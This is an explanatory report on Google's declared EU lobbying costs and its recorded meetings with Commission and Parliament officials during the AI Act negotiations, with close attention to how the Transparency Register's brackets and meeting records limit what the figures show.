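# Google's declared EU lobbying spending during the AI Act negotiations

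## The AI Act negotiations and the EU lobby register

Google estimated in the EU Transparency Register that it spent between €5.5 million and €6 million a year on lobbying the European Union around the time the EU was writing the AI Act, its law on artificial intelligence. The register is a public database in which organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their interests, staff and yearly costs. *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021), a study for the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, lists Google's spending as €5.75 million, the most of any company. The groups' update two years later listed €5.5 million, according to The Next Web's *Tech companies spend €113M per year on lobbying EU policies* (2023). Both figures are the bottom of a range, because companies report a cost bracket rather than an exact sum.

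Google's declared spending covers all of its EU lobbying. A company lists in its register entry the laws it is trying to influence but gives only one cost range for all of them, so nobody outside Google can tell from the entry how much it spent on the AI Act. The EU was also working on other laws that mattered a great deal to Google. Bank and colleagues wrote mostly about two of them, the Digital Services Act (on what online platforms must do about illegal and harmful content) and the Digital Markets Act (on the market power of the largest platforms).

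A filing covers the company's last closed financial year, and Euronews (2021) reported that the 2021 study used filings up to mid-June of that year. Google's €5.75 million therefore covers 2020 at the latest, before the AI Act was proposed. The €5.5 million covers 2022 at the latest.

### How the AI Act became law

Three institutions make most EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, and the Council of the EU, made up of national government ministers, each work out their own amendments. Both must agree on the text for it to become law, so negotiators from Parliament and Council meet privately with the Commission to settle their differences, in sessions called trilogues. Lobbyists can therefore target Commission officials before a text exists, then MEPs and the 27 governments, and finally the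 few negotiators in the trilogues.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council settled its position in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. Trilogues ran through the second half of 2023 and produced a political deal that December. The Act entered into force in August 2024, with most of its duties applying later, in stages.

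Google's two declared figures leave out a good part of the negotiations. The 2022 costs are from the year when the Council was finishing its text. Google could only declare its costs for 2023, the year of the Parliament vote and the trilogues, after it had closed its books for that year, and by then the watchdog groups had published their update.

### The risk categories, and AI with no fixed use

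The Commission's proposal regulated AI systems according to what people use them for. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It classed systems as high-risk if their use in areas like hiring, credit, education or policing could seriously harm people. The company that develops a high-risk system, which the Act calls the provider, would have to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works, allow for human oversight and show that it meets the rules before selling it. A third group of systems would only have to meet transparency rules, such as making sure a chatbot's users know that they are talking to a machine. All other systems, such as spam filters, would face no new duties.

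The risk categories depend on a system having an intended purpose. A CV-screening tool, for example, is high-risk because of what it is meant to do. But a large language model has no particular purpose. The same model can draft an email, write code or rank job applicants, and its developer may not know which of these a customer intends. Lawmakers came to call this general-purpose AI (GPAI), though in 2023 Parliament preferred "foundation model", meaning a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks.

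Lawmakers could force such models into the scheme in two obvious ways, and both had a problem. They could leave the model alone and regulate only the high-risk product built on it, but the duties would then fall on a smaller company or on the deployer (the organisation that uses the system for a particular purpose), and neither can inspect the training data or change how the model works. Or they could treat every general-purpose model as high-risk because someone might use it that way, which would apply the strictest duties even to a model used mostly for writing emails.

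Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, published before the trilogues, names Google and Microsoft as typical developers of general-purpose AI, because few others have the data and hardware to build it. Rules for developers would therefore apply largely to these two companies, which had a lot of money at stake. The final Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, outside the original risk categories.

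### What a company must declare

Parliament and the Commission set up the EU lobby register in 2011 and revised it in 2014. The *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) between the Commission, Parliament and Council sets its present rules and took effect on 1 July 2021. Parliament approved the agreement by 645 votes to 5, with 49 abstentions (European Parliament, 2021).

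The pact applies to anyone who tries to influence EU policy, legislation or decision-making, whether through meetings, consultations, campaigns, position papers or commissioned research. It excludes chance encounters, answers to an institution's direct request for facts, and submissions in legal and administrative proceedings, including competition cases. Google has fought several large competition cases against the Commission, and what it spent on defending itself in them does not count as lobbying under these rules.

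Registration is still formally voluntary. In 2021, the institutions committed themselves to "conditionality", meaning that lobbyists must register before doing certain things. An unregistered company cannot meet a Commissioner or a member of a Commissioner's cabinet (the private office of political advisers), or get a long-term pass to Parliament. The Council, previously an observer, also joined as a full partner in 2021.

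The registration requirement for meetings with lobbyists was narrow while the AI Act was under negotiation. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, found that none of the three institutions required registration for meetings with staff below the rank of director-general, the official who heads a department. MEPs were advised, but not required, to meet only registered lobbyists. The Commission has since extended its rule to all staff with management functions, according to *Transparency in European Public Affairs*, a 2025 presentation by Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel, three officials who help run the register.

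For a company that lobbies on its own behalf, the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines* set out what goes into the yearly cost estimate:

- pay and benefits of lobbying staff, in proportion to the time they spend on it;
- a matching share of rent, equipment and other office costs;
- in-house campaigns, advertising, events and publications;
- travel, fees and other costs of attending policy events;
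- fees to consultancies, law firms and other subcontractors for lobbying work;
- membership fees to trade associations and similar networks, in part;
- any other relevant cost.

Organisations declare staff time as full-time equivalents (FTE). Based on a 40-hour week, three employees who spend 40, 20 and 10 hours a week on lobbying count as 1.75 FTE. If an association spends 60% of its time on EU lobbying, its members should declare 60% of the fees they pay it. Consultancies and associations may report the same money that their clients and members declare. The rules allow this to avoid understating the total, but adding up entries across the register therefore counts some money twice.

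A corporate group makes one entry in the register, which should cover the lobbying of all its subsidiaries. The company adds up its lobbying costs and reports the bracket they fall into. Between €3 million and €7 million, each bracket is €500,000 wide, so the public can't distinguish spending of €5,500,000 from spending of €5,999,999. The company should keep a record of its calculation in case the register's staff ask for it.

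Every registrant must update its entry at least once every 12 months. If its information changes between updates, it should correct the entry, ideally at once and in any case within three months. If it misses the yearly update, the system automatically suspends the entry and deletes it 15 working days later.

### Checks and sanctions

The register's Secretariat, a joint body of officials from the three institutions, checks the entries. The auditors counted the equivalent of 10 full-time staff in 2022, for more than 12,000 entries, and found no team that worked only on the register. Between 2019 and 2022 the Secretariat checked an average of 34% of registrants a year. Its software could flag entries with inconsistent data, but the auditors found that staff did not use this feature systematically when choosing whom to check.

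*Deep Pockets, Open Doors* (Kergueno, Aiossa and colleagues, 2021), a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, cites the Secretariat's own tally for 2019, in which only 53.6% of 4,559 quality checks on entries were satisfactory. An entry can fail for reasons unrelated to money, such as an organisation that should not be on the register, so the failure rate is not an estimate of how many companies misstate their costs, though it does make it hard to take any single entry on trust.

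Google's €5.75 million figure also predates the reform of the register, while its €5.5 million figure comes from the new system. Until 2021, an entry went online as soon as an applicant submitted it. Now the Secretariat first confirms that the applicant is eligible, and existing registrants had to refile on a new form by 30 April 2022. The auditors saw some improvement. Checks led to the removal of an average of 24% of the registrants examined in 2019–2021, and 14% in 2022.

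More recent numbers suggest that much of the checking now focuses on new applicants. Navarro and colleagues report 4,441 checks on existing registrations in 2024. In 2025, there had been a little over 1,800 such checks by mid-November, compared with more than 6,000 on new applications. These checks are not audits of a company's accounts. The Secretariat can ask for supporting material, but the registrant is still responsible for the accuracy of its filing.

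Sanctions are weak because the 2021 agreement is not a law, and the institutions that bound themselves by it cannot use it to fine anyone. The Secretariat can remove a lobbyist from the register. In serious cases, it can also bar the lobbyist from returning for between 20 working days and two years and publish the decision. On average, 990 registrants a year were removed between 2019 and 2022, nearly all because they had missed an update or failed a routine check. Only six removals in those four years followed a complaint and an investigation, and one of these brought a ban. Germany, whose register is based on legislation, can fine a lobbyist up to €50,000 for an intentional violation.

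If someone complains that a company's declared cost figure is wrong, the company can correct it within 20 working days of hearing about the complaint, and the Secretariat then closes the case. Removal from the register would hurt a company like Google, which would lose its meetings with Commissioners, but a correction that looks honest is enough to avoid it. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, went further than the auditors and found maladministration because the Secretariat had failed to carry out meaningful investigations, according to an auditors' press release that the documentation centre CDE Almería reposted.

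The agreement was due for review by July 2025. A working group of the three institutions published its minutes and a list of possible changes on the EU Transparency Register website that November.

### Who compiles the figures

Most of what the public knows about Google's filings comes through campaigners. Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Cologne research corporate lobbying and argue for tighter limits on it. Together they run LobbyFacts, a website that archives register entries and lists of Commission meetings so that anyone can follow a company's declared costs over several years.

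LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) calls for a legally binding register with real penalties for false data, an end to privileged access for industry, and "firewalls" to shield decisions on climate and digital rights from corporate lobbyists. The campaigners depend on the current register as a source, but the same report describes it as "riddled with inaccurate data". Among 189 commercial registrants that declared €1 million or more, the two groups found at least 16 whose figures looked implausibly high, and they suspect some of the bigger lobbies of declaring too little.

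Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) handles the numbers fairly conservatively, using the lower value of each range except in the smallest bracket, where it uses the midpoint. Bank and colleagues write that large lobbying budgets "have a significant impact on EU policy-makers", but even an accurate table of declared costs cannot establish that.

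Transparency International EU, the Brussels office of the worldwide anti-corruption movement, has a somewhat different agenda. Kergueno and colleagues accept that lobbying can improve policy when it is open and ethical. They want officials at every level to meet only registered lobbyists, and they also want a single searchable record of all lobby meetings and an independent ethics body. They use the lower end of the range and list Google at €5.75 million, the same figure as Bank and colleagues. Both teams took it from Google's own register entry, so the match shows that they copied the entry correctly but does not independently confirm the sum.

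## What Google declared, and what the figure leaves out

Google reports its EU lobbying costs under register number 03181945560-59, in an entry now named "Google Ireland Limited and its affiliates". Cann (2017), in *Google*, an article for LobbyFacts, gives between €600,000 and €700,000 for 2011 and at least €4.25 million for 2015. By 2017, about four years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Google was already spending nearly $7 million, or roughly €6 million, a year, according to Statista's *Companies spending the most on EU lobbying*.

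Most later figures come from the watchdog groups and press coverage of their studies. LobbyControl's *Lobby expenses and number of lobbyists top 20 companies* gives Google's entry as of December 2023. AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025* lists the top ten spenders from the groups' October 2025 study, with Google in joint fifth place. LobbyControl's 2026 league table shows that Google's declared costs rose by €1 million in the year to May 2026. The Register's *Google officially doubles EU lobbying* (2015) gives an early staff count.

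| Financial year | Declared costs (lower end) | FTE | Filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | €3.5 million | 9 | Entry in April 2015 (The Register) |
| 2015 | €4.25 million | | Entry in February 2017 (Cann) |
| 2017 | about €6 million | | Filing for 2017 (Statista) |
| 2020 at the latest | €5.75 million | 5 or 5.5 | Entry in June 2021 (Bank and colleagues) |
| 2022 at the latest | €5.5 million | 8.7 | Entry in December 2023 (LobbyControl) |
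| 2024, or possibly 2023 | €4.5 million | | Entry in October 2025 (AppleInsider) |
| probably 2025 | about €5.5 million (inferred) | | Entry in May 2026 (LobbyControl) |

### What the ranges hide

The drop from €5.75 million to €5.5 million may not reflect a fall in spending, because the watchdogs count the lower end of each declared bracket and the brackets have changed. Brackets at this level used to be €250,000 wide; Cann quotes Google's 2015 costs as €4,250,000 to €4,499,999. Google's €5.75 million therefore meant between €5.75 million and €6 million, while the current bracket runs from €5.5 million to €6 million. If Google had spent €5.8 million under both systems, it would seem to have cut its budget by €250,000. The two filings are consistent with anything from a rise of almost €250,000 to a fall of almost €500,000.

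The next drop is real if Google filled in the form correctly. The brackets for €5.5 million and €4.5 million are both half a million wide, so Google's costs must have fallen by more than €500,000, and perhaps by nearly €1.5 million. AppleInsider does not give the financial year for the lower figure. Companies have to refile every 12 months, so an entry online in October 2025 should cover 2024, or 2023 if Google last filed late the year before. Either way, Google's declared spending fell during the trilogues or the final adoption of the AI Act. It may have fallen because the EU finished the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act in 2022, which left Google with fewer big laws to lobby on, but that is a guess.

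A separate figure for Google's lobbying costs in 2023, the year of the trilogues, would help. The groups published their studies of the tech sector in 2021, 2023 and 2025, and a filing from 2024 falls between the last two. LobbyFacts has copied the register daily since 2012 and should have that filing.

The €4.5 million figure is consistent with another published total. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinationals, puts the combined EU lobbying spending of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than €35 million in 2025. AppleInsider lists €10 million for Meta and €7 million each for Microsoft, Apple and Amazon. Adding Google's €4.5 million gives €35.5 million.

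Google's 2026 level has to be inferred. LobbyControl's league table shows Amazon up €2 million in a year to €9 million and Apple up €1 million to €8 million, so both must have started from €7 million, their figure in the October 2025 study. If Google's €1 million rise also started from its October figure, it now declares about €5.5 million, the same as in 2023.

### Google and the rest of the sector

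The watchdogs' headlines are about the whole digital industry, whose declared spending has grown quickly. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, puts the latest total at €151 million a year, more than 50% above the figure in the 2021 study. Google's share of the total has halved.

| Study | Whole sector | Google | Google's share | Meta | Apple | Amazon |
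|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €97m | €5.75m | 5.9% | €5.5m | €3.5m | €2.75m |
| 2023 | €113m | €5.5m | 4.9% | €8m | €7m | €2.75m |
| 2025 | €151m | €4.5m | 3.0% | €10m | €7m | €7m |

Between 2021 and 2023, the sector's total declared lobbying spending rose by €16 million. Meta and Apple accounted for €6 million of that. LobbyControl's *Lobbying power of Amazon, Google and Co. continues to grow* reports that the chipmaker Qualcomm went from €1.75 million to €4 million, so these three companies produced about half of the increase. Google contributed nothing to it. When the 2023 figures came out, Bram Vranken, a campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory, said that Big Tech's presence had "continued to grow exponentially". That exaggerates the sector's growth, which was 16.5% in two years, and is wrong about Google's declared spending.

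Part of the later growth also comes from new registrants. *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025) reports that the number of digital companies and associations on the register rose from 565 to 733 between 2023 and 2025. Some of the new registrants are AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Others probably registered because of rules from December 2024 that make the Commission record its mid-level officials' meetings with lobbyists. A firm that had lobbied for years without registering would add to the 2025 total even if its spending had not increased.

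Google's declared lobbying staff rose nearly 60%, from 5.5 to 8.7 full-time equivalents (FTE), according to LobbyControl's 2023 update, while its costs stayed roughly the same. Bank and colleagues also give the earlier figure as 5.5 in their chart, but as 5 in their text. Google may have hired people as the AI Act went through Parliament and the Council, or it may have recalculated its staff time for the register's new form. The longer series makes a hiring spree less obvious, since Google had already declared 9 FTE for 2014, when its costs were much lower.

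The cost figure clearly covers much more than salaries. Bank and colleagues found that Google spent €1.28 million of its €5.75 million on outside consultancies. The other €4.5 million or so works out at more than €800,000 for each full-time lobbyist, so a large part of it must have gone on expenses such as events, advertising and memberships.

### One total for every law

In 2020 Google had lobbying priorities other than AI. Its strategy paper on the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act leaked that October. According to Bank and colleagues, the paper treats think-tank publications on the two laws as key moments in the campaign. The €5.75 million can include at most some early lobbying on the Commission's preparations for the AI Act.

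The €5.5 million is a better candidate, because the Council and Parliament were both working on the AI Act in 2022. But Google's declared total would have stayed flat even if it had moved half of its lobbyists from the platform laws to the AI Act that year.

Some spending on the AI Act may also be missing from the EU figure. Bank and colleagues warn that entries often leave out the lobbying of national governments on EU laws. A company could lobby on the AI Act in Berlin or Paris as well as in Brussels. Google has a separate entry in the German Bundestag's lobby register (2025), which states that it lobbies only in its own interest, both directly and through contractors. Kergueno and colleagues found that companies also lobby national officials on EU policy in France and Ireland, with less public scrutiny than in Brussels.

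### Money spent through others

Google does much of its influence work through other organisations. Under the register's rules, Google's own figure includes some of the money it spends this way, and how much depends on what Google pays for.

Consultancies are the clearest case, because Google has to count what it pays them for lobbying. It used 12 of them in 2019 and 2020. Google should also know the sums, because its *Government Relations and Interest Representation Requirements* (2023) require consultancies to send it a summary of their work and fees every quarter. The same document requires Google's EU lobbying contractors to join the register. Marinescu reports that, more recently, the five largest tech firms together spent over €9 million a year on consultancies and similar support. Amazon, Apple and Meta account for about €6.6 million of that, which leaves roughly €2.4 million for Google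 and Microsoft combined.

Spending on economic studies is harder to trace. In May 2021 the consultancy Compass Lexecon published a Google-commissioned study that criticised the Digital Markets Act. The next day, a speaker from the consultancy presented the critique at a think-tank event that Google sponsored, with an MEP and a member of a Council working party also on the programme. Bank and colleagues point out that Compass Lexecon was not on the register. Google should still have counted the fee if it commissioned the study to influence the law, but outsiders can't check whether it counted the fee.

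Google belongs to the trade association DigitalEurope, whose lobbying budget was €1.25 million in the 2021 study and grew by about the same amount between the 2023 and 2025 studies. Google's figure should include the lobbying share of its own membership fee but not other members' fees, even when the association argues for something Google wants. Adding DigitalEurope's whole budget to Google's would be wrong too, because the association also speaks for manufacturers, banks and drug companies. Its director-general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, told The Brussels Times that the digitalisation of European industries had driven its growth (*Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*).

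Allied for Startups presents itself as a voice for young companies, but Google, Facebook, Amazon, Apple and Pinterest fund it. It argued for self-regulation in the Digital Services Act and said that startups need the big platforms to reach customers. Google's leaked strategy paper mentions the group's work on that law. Allied for Startups did not answer LobbyControl's questions about its relationship with Google. Startup founders may sincerely hold these views, since many young companies depend on Google's app store or advertising, but a policymaker who hears them from a startup group may not know who funds it. If Google pays the group a membership fee, the share that goes to lobbying also counts toward Google's declared spending.

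Bank and colleagues also found links between Google and 19 think tanks. Until 2020, Google's register entry did not list all of them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Digital Lobby* (2020) names Google among several tech companies with incomplete lists, and calls such omissions from the register a clear violation of the guidelines. LobbyControl filed a complaint with the register's Secretariat and sent an open letter to Google's chief executive and its top EU lobbyist. Google then added more of its ties, but the watchdogs believe the list was still incomplete.

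Think tanks with links to Google do not always take its side. Bruegel and the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) both take money from all five of the largest tech firms, according to Marinescu. Yet Bank and colleagues describe CERRE's study of the Digital Markets Act as rather balanced, and note that Bruegel asked for stricter merger controls, which Google would be unlikely to welcome. By contrast, before the Commission had released its planned rules for platforms, the European Centre for International Political Economy published a Google-sponsored study estimating that they would cost about €85 billion. Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the Commission, called it "ridiculous".

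The rules seem to cover part of this money, such as membership fees and payments for a study or an event meant to influence EU policy. They are less clear about general donations for research. Since September 2021, non-commercial organisations have declared their whole budget and main funders instead of a lobbying budget, so a think tank's own entry can show that Google supports it but not how much it spends on influencing the EU.

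Academic funding is even further from lobbying in the ordinary sense. *How Big Tech money skews the European playing-field* (Social Europe, 2021) raised the issue of Google's support for European academic institutes. Google has also funded a chair at the College of Europe in Bruges, a postgraduate school that trains many future EU officials. The guidelines' list of costs has no item for university chairs. Google would have to count the money under "any other relevant cost" if the funding was meant to influence EU policy, but it could reasonably answer that it was paying for teaching and research.

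### Does Google declare too little?

The watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl look for under-reporting by checking whether a company's declared costs seem too low for the staff, offices and memberships it lists. One example in their *The EU's lobby league table* (2025) was Nestlé, which declared less than €500,000 a year while listing 8.5 full-time-equivalent lobbyists and a Brussels office. They complained to the Secretariat, which agreed that nine corporate lobbies had substantially under-reported. Nestlé raised its figure by €850,000.

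However, the complaint exposed far more overstated spending than understated spending. LobbyControl reports that companies and associations added €2.45 million to their entries and subtracted €23.1 million, while entries worth another €22.2 million left the register. Judging by these corrections, a large figure in the register is at least as likely to be wrong as a small one.

LobbyControl's 2026 report discusses new suspects, including Danone, the airline KLM and the arms manufacturer Leonardo, but not Google. Google's entry looks plausible by the groups' own test, because it declared about as many lobbyists as Nestlé and more than ten times the money. But the test can only catch entries whose figures are inconsistent with each other, so a company that left out a sponsored study or a think-tank fee would pass if the rest of its figure was large enough. Google's list of think tanks in 2020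 was incomplete, which is a reason for some suspicion, but nobody has shown that Google also left payments to the missing organisations out of its costs.

The Register argued in 2015 that Google's true spending was surely higher than its filing, because the filing left out the cost of ongoing disputes. The EU's lobbying register excludes competition cases, so this complaint is more about the rules than about Google's honesty. When The Brussels Times asked the top ten spenders about the October 2025 study, Amazon replied that it works with trade associations and think tanks on issues that matter to its customers and sellers. The newspaper printed no reply from Google.

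## Google's recorded meetings with the Commission and Parliament

The Commission and Parliament publish lists of their meetings with lobbyists and the subject of each one. Campaigners can therefore pick out the meetings on AI, but not Google's spending on AI lobbying, because Google declares its lobbying costs as a single total. Corporate Europe Observatory first counted these meetings for its February 2023 report on the AI Act. *Byte by byte*, which it wrote during the trilogues, added figures for 2023.

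| Meetings on AI | Total | Industry and trade associations | Civil society | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, up to 16 January 2023 | 1,012 | 56% | 13% | 28 |
| Parliament, 2023 up to 12 October | 277 | 185 (67%) | about 10% | at least 4 |
| Commission, 2023 | 97 | 84 (87%) | 12 (12%) | 10 |

### How the campaigners counted

The Parliament figures come from Parltrack, a project that automatically copies records from Parliament's website into a database. It found 35,287 published lobby meetings on all subjects by 16 January 2023, and 51,846 by 12 October. Corporate Europe Observatory counted a meeting as about AI if its title or "related" field contained "AI", "artificial intelligence" or a similar phrase in any language. It then used public information to sort the lobbyists into industry, trade associations, civil society, academia and public bodies, and left the category blank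 if it found nothing.

A keyword search like this misses conversations about the AI Act that MEPs logged under labels such as "digital policy", and it picks up meetings about other AI topics, such as AI in hospitals, that had nothing to do with the law. The first count also included any meeting that mentioned AIDA, a temporary Parliament committee that studied AI in general. The 1,012 meetings were therefore about AI, and an unknown share concerned the Act.

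*Byte by byte* explains its method only for the Parliament data. For the Commission, it gives the totals for senior officials but not the search terms. Its 2023 figures do not cover the full year because the article came out before the political deal in December.

### Where Google ranked

By January 2023, MEPs had recorded meetings on AI with 551 lobbyists, most of whom had only one or a few. Google had the most with 28, followed by the European consumer organisation BEUC with 18, Microsoft with 14, Siemens with 12 and the digital rights network EDRi with 11. Google's meetings made up less than 3% of the total.

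Parliament's busiest month in 2023 was March, with 67 meetings. That month the two MEPs leading the work on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed that systems like ChatGPT, which write complex text without human oversight, should count as high-risk. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven meetings with MEPs in March, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that Google, Microsoft and the Chamber had by far the most meetings over the year, but gives no yearly total for Google.

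Of the 277 meetings, 225 took place before Parliament voted in June. The Commission's meetings on AI peaked in June and July, as the trilogues began. Google had ten such meetings with Commissioners and their cabinets in 2023, more than any other lobbyist and two fewer than all civil society groups together. The other four lobbyists in the top five were also big technology companies.

Google led such rankings before the AI Act existed. Kergueno and colleagues counted 212 Google meetings with the 2014–2019 Commission on all subjects, compared with 221 for Microsoft and Facebook combined. Google's first place on AI may be due as much to its general standing in Brussels as to any special effort on this law.

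### Pichai's meetings and the AI Pact

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, met Commission President Ursula von der Leyen on 30 March 2022. Holder obtained the Commission's short notes of the meeting through a freedom-of-information request (*Meeting between Google and President von der Leyen*, 2022). According to minutes quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, Pichai said that the transatlantic relationship on responsible AI was "even more important" since Russia's attack on Ukraine. Corporate Europe Observatory sees this as part of a push against strict rules. It may have been, but Pichai doesn't ask for any change to the AI Act in the quoted words.

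Pichai was also due to meet the competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, that day to discuss competition and digital issues, according to Reuters' *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai to meet EU antitrust chief March 30* (2022). The documents that Holder obtained include a report of that meeting and briefings for 30 March on the Digital Services Act, the Data Act, data protection and liability for AI products. None of the 30 March briefings has the AI Act in its title. Pichai and Vestager had also met the previous November, when officials prepared briefings on the Digital Services Act, cloud computing and EU–US trade and technology talks, according to the list of released files in *Access to documents request*. Because the agenda was so wide, an official's wording of one line can determine whether a meeting is counted as being about AI.

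The best-known meeting took place on 24 May 2023, three weeks before Parliament's vote. Pichai met Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, and two members of Breton's cabinet, according to van Vucht's *Google meeting 2023-05-24*. Breton then announced that he and Pichai had agreed to work with all AI developers on an "AI Pact", a set of voluntary commitments for the period before the Act's duties applied. Euronews reported at the time that the details were still unclear.

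Corporate Europe Observatory describes the pact as a non-enforceable commitment to self-regulate, one of the voluntary schemes that technology companies had wanted from the start. Google gained something from appearing as the Commission's partner while MEPs were deciding how strictly to regulate it. But Breton presented the pact as a stopgap and, according to VOA Africa, urged governments and MEPs to finish the binding rules before the end of the year. The Commission later released its internal report of the meeting, its briefing and a letter that Google sent on 5 June, all listed in *Documents related to 24.05.2023 meeting with Google*.

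Google had at least one more meeting that month, with Commissioner Věra Jourová on 29 May, and Duffy (2024) obtained documents about it (*Věra Jourová meeting with Google 2023-05-29*). Three others took place during the trilogues. Duffy (2024) requested the records of a meeting with two members of Jourová's cabinet (*2023-09-26 Meeting with Google*), Van Vucht requested those of a meeting with two members of Breton's cabinet (*2023-10-04 Google Meeting*), and Schenk requested those of a meeting with Jourová herself (*2023-10-25 Meeting with Google and Jourová*). The requests list the participants but not the subject. Jourová also dealt with disinformation, so adding all of these meetings to Google's AI total would be a mistake.

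Minutes of other meetings show more clearly what Google could gain from talking to officials. In one meeting, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, the Commission told Google that a developer of general-purpose AI might escape some duties by stating that its system could not be used for high-risk purposes. According to the minutes, Google was concerned about this. Google thus learned how officials interpreted a draft still under negotiation and let them know which part it disliked.

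### Meetings missing from the record

While the EU was negotiating the Act, the Commission published only the meetings of Commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general, about 400 people according to Bion's *Von der Leyen II Commission adopts its internal working rules*. Directors and heads of unit, who handle much of the technical detail, did not have to publish theirs. Google's ten meetings are therefore a minimum. Its share of all meetings is harder to estimate. If lower-ranking officials mostly met companies that could send engineers, the published figures understate industry's share. But a famous chief executive can get an appointment with a Commissioner more easily than a small charity can, so Google's share could also be lower among the unpublished meetings.

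*Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) extended the duty to all managers down to heads of unit from 1 January 2025. Within two weeks of a meeting, they must publish its date, place, participating organisations and subject, along with minutes of the main points. The register's exemption for answers to officials' direct requests applies here too, so if officials ask a Google engineer to come in and explain a model, the meeting may still not appear in the public record.

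The change extended to about 1,100 more officials. Kergueno (2025), in *New data, more corporate access?*, counted 5,813 published Commission meetings in the first months of the new mandate, against 2,183 in a similar period of the previous one. This increase does not show that lobbying doubled, because the later count covers more officials.

MacRumors' *Apple Now Spends Over $8 Million Lobbying the EU Annually* reports that Google had 35 Commission meetings between January and June 2025, a figure taken from a later Corporate Europe Observatory dataset. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ten, because those were meetings on AI alone, while the 35 cover every subject, and nearly four times as many officials now report their meetings. AI came up in 58 of the 146 meetings that the Commission logged with Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, or about 40%. At that rate,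 Google would have had about 14 meetings on AI in half a year, but there is no way of knowing how many of those the Commission would have published under the old rules.

Parliament's records were less complete. Only committee chairs, rapporteurs (the MEPs who lead the work on a law) and shadow rapporteurs (who follow it for the other party groups) had to report meetings, and only on laws they were responsible for. Reporting was voluntary for everyone else. Kergueno and colleagues found in 2021 that 52% of MEPs had published no meetings. Some MEPs required to report meetings on the AI Act did so only after Corporate Europe Observatory contacted them, and the far-right Identity and Democracy group reported no meetings on AI.

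These omissions make the total too low, but they could push Google's share either way, because the party groups differed in whom they met most. The centre-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group accounted for 61% of industry's meetings and 23% of civil society's, while the Greens and the Left accounted for 13% of industry's and nearly half of civil society's. If the MEPs who reported their meetings were mostly those who also met campaigners, the published figures make the balance between industry and civil society look more even than it was. MEPs also don't always enter an organisation under its registered name (Kergueno 2026, *Who really has the EU's ear?*), so a count can miss some of a company's meetings.

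MEPs' assistants did not have to report meetings either, though they do much of the drafting. One told Corporate Europe Observatory that successful lobbyists know "it is more productive to meet with the assistant", and described how a company with a permanent office near Parliament builds these contacts over years. The records therefore probably omit more meetings by Google than by a small campaign group. Parliament has since made reporting compulsory for all MEPs and their assistants.

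The Council had no duty to publish lobby meetings. A few national delegations in Brussels voluntarily published those of their top officials, but there was no general record of Google's meetings with the 27 governments. Google did lobby governments, sending them position papers during the trilogues, so leaving the Council out must understate Google's contacts by an unknown amount.

Other contacts would not appear in a list of Google's meetings even if everyone followed the rules. In April 2022 Google sponsored a Politico event on AI. A Google vice-president spoke there about the company's position, and Benifei and Axel Voss, a shadow rapporteur, took part. Trade associations' meetings are listed under their own entries. DOT Europe, which has big technology companies on its board, had nine meetings with MEPs on AI, none of which is among Google's 28.

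### Did access bring influence?

The watchdogs argue that 84 meetings against 12 amounts to privileged access. Corporate Europe Observatory also concludes that the lobbying appears to have worked, because in the months after the March peak, Parliament dropped the idea of treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk and chose lighter duties for foundation models.

The timing is weak evidence that the meetings influenced MEPs. A controversial proposal gives companies a reason to ask for meetings and MEPs a reason to compromise, so the meetings and the compromise would probably both have happened in some form even if the meetings had changed nobody's mind. Voss objected to the March proposal because it would class many harmless activities as high-risk, and he may have believed this before any lobbyist contacted him. Parliament still put duties on foundation models that their developers considered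 too onerous.

The party figures are similarly hard to interpret. The groups that met industry most also proposed the lighter rules for general-purpose AI, but companies may have preferred to visit MEPs who already agreed with them. Such visits can still matter, because a sympathetic MEP can use a company's arguments or wording in an amendment. The figures also include meetings with opponents. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, met OpenAI and Microsoft, although her group wanted AI with no fixed use to be classified as high-risk.

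Officials also have good reasons to meet the companies they regulate. Nobody in the Commission can be an expert on everything, and officials writing rules for the largest models should talk to a company that builds them. In a 2013 survey of 600 European parliamentarians and officials cited by Kergueno and colleagues, 89% agreed that ethical and transparent lobbying helps policy development. Jourová (2023) wrote in *Answer given by Vice-President Jourová on behalf of the European Commission* that commissioners meet stakeholders to broaden their information and hear different perspectives.

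The need for technical knowledge justifies Google's ten meetings much better than it justifies the overall ratio. It doesn't explain why senior Commission officials had only one recorded AI meeting with academics or research institutes in 2023, since university researchers also know how these models work and most have less money at stake. MEPs had held about 130 meetings with academics, think tanks and research institutes by January 2023.

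The imbalance was smaller in Parliament. BEUC, EDRi and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch were among the ten most frequent visitors, with 38 meetings between them, ten more than Google. The other seven, six companies and one trade association, had 91. Campaigners told Corporate Europe Observatory that they found MEPs more receptive than the Council, where lobbying meetings cannot be counted.

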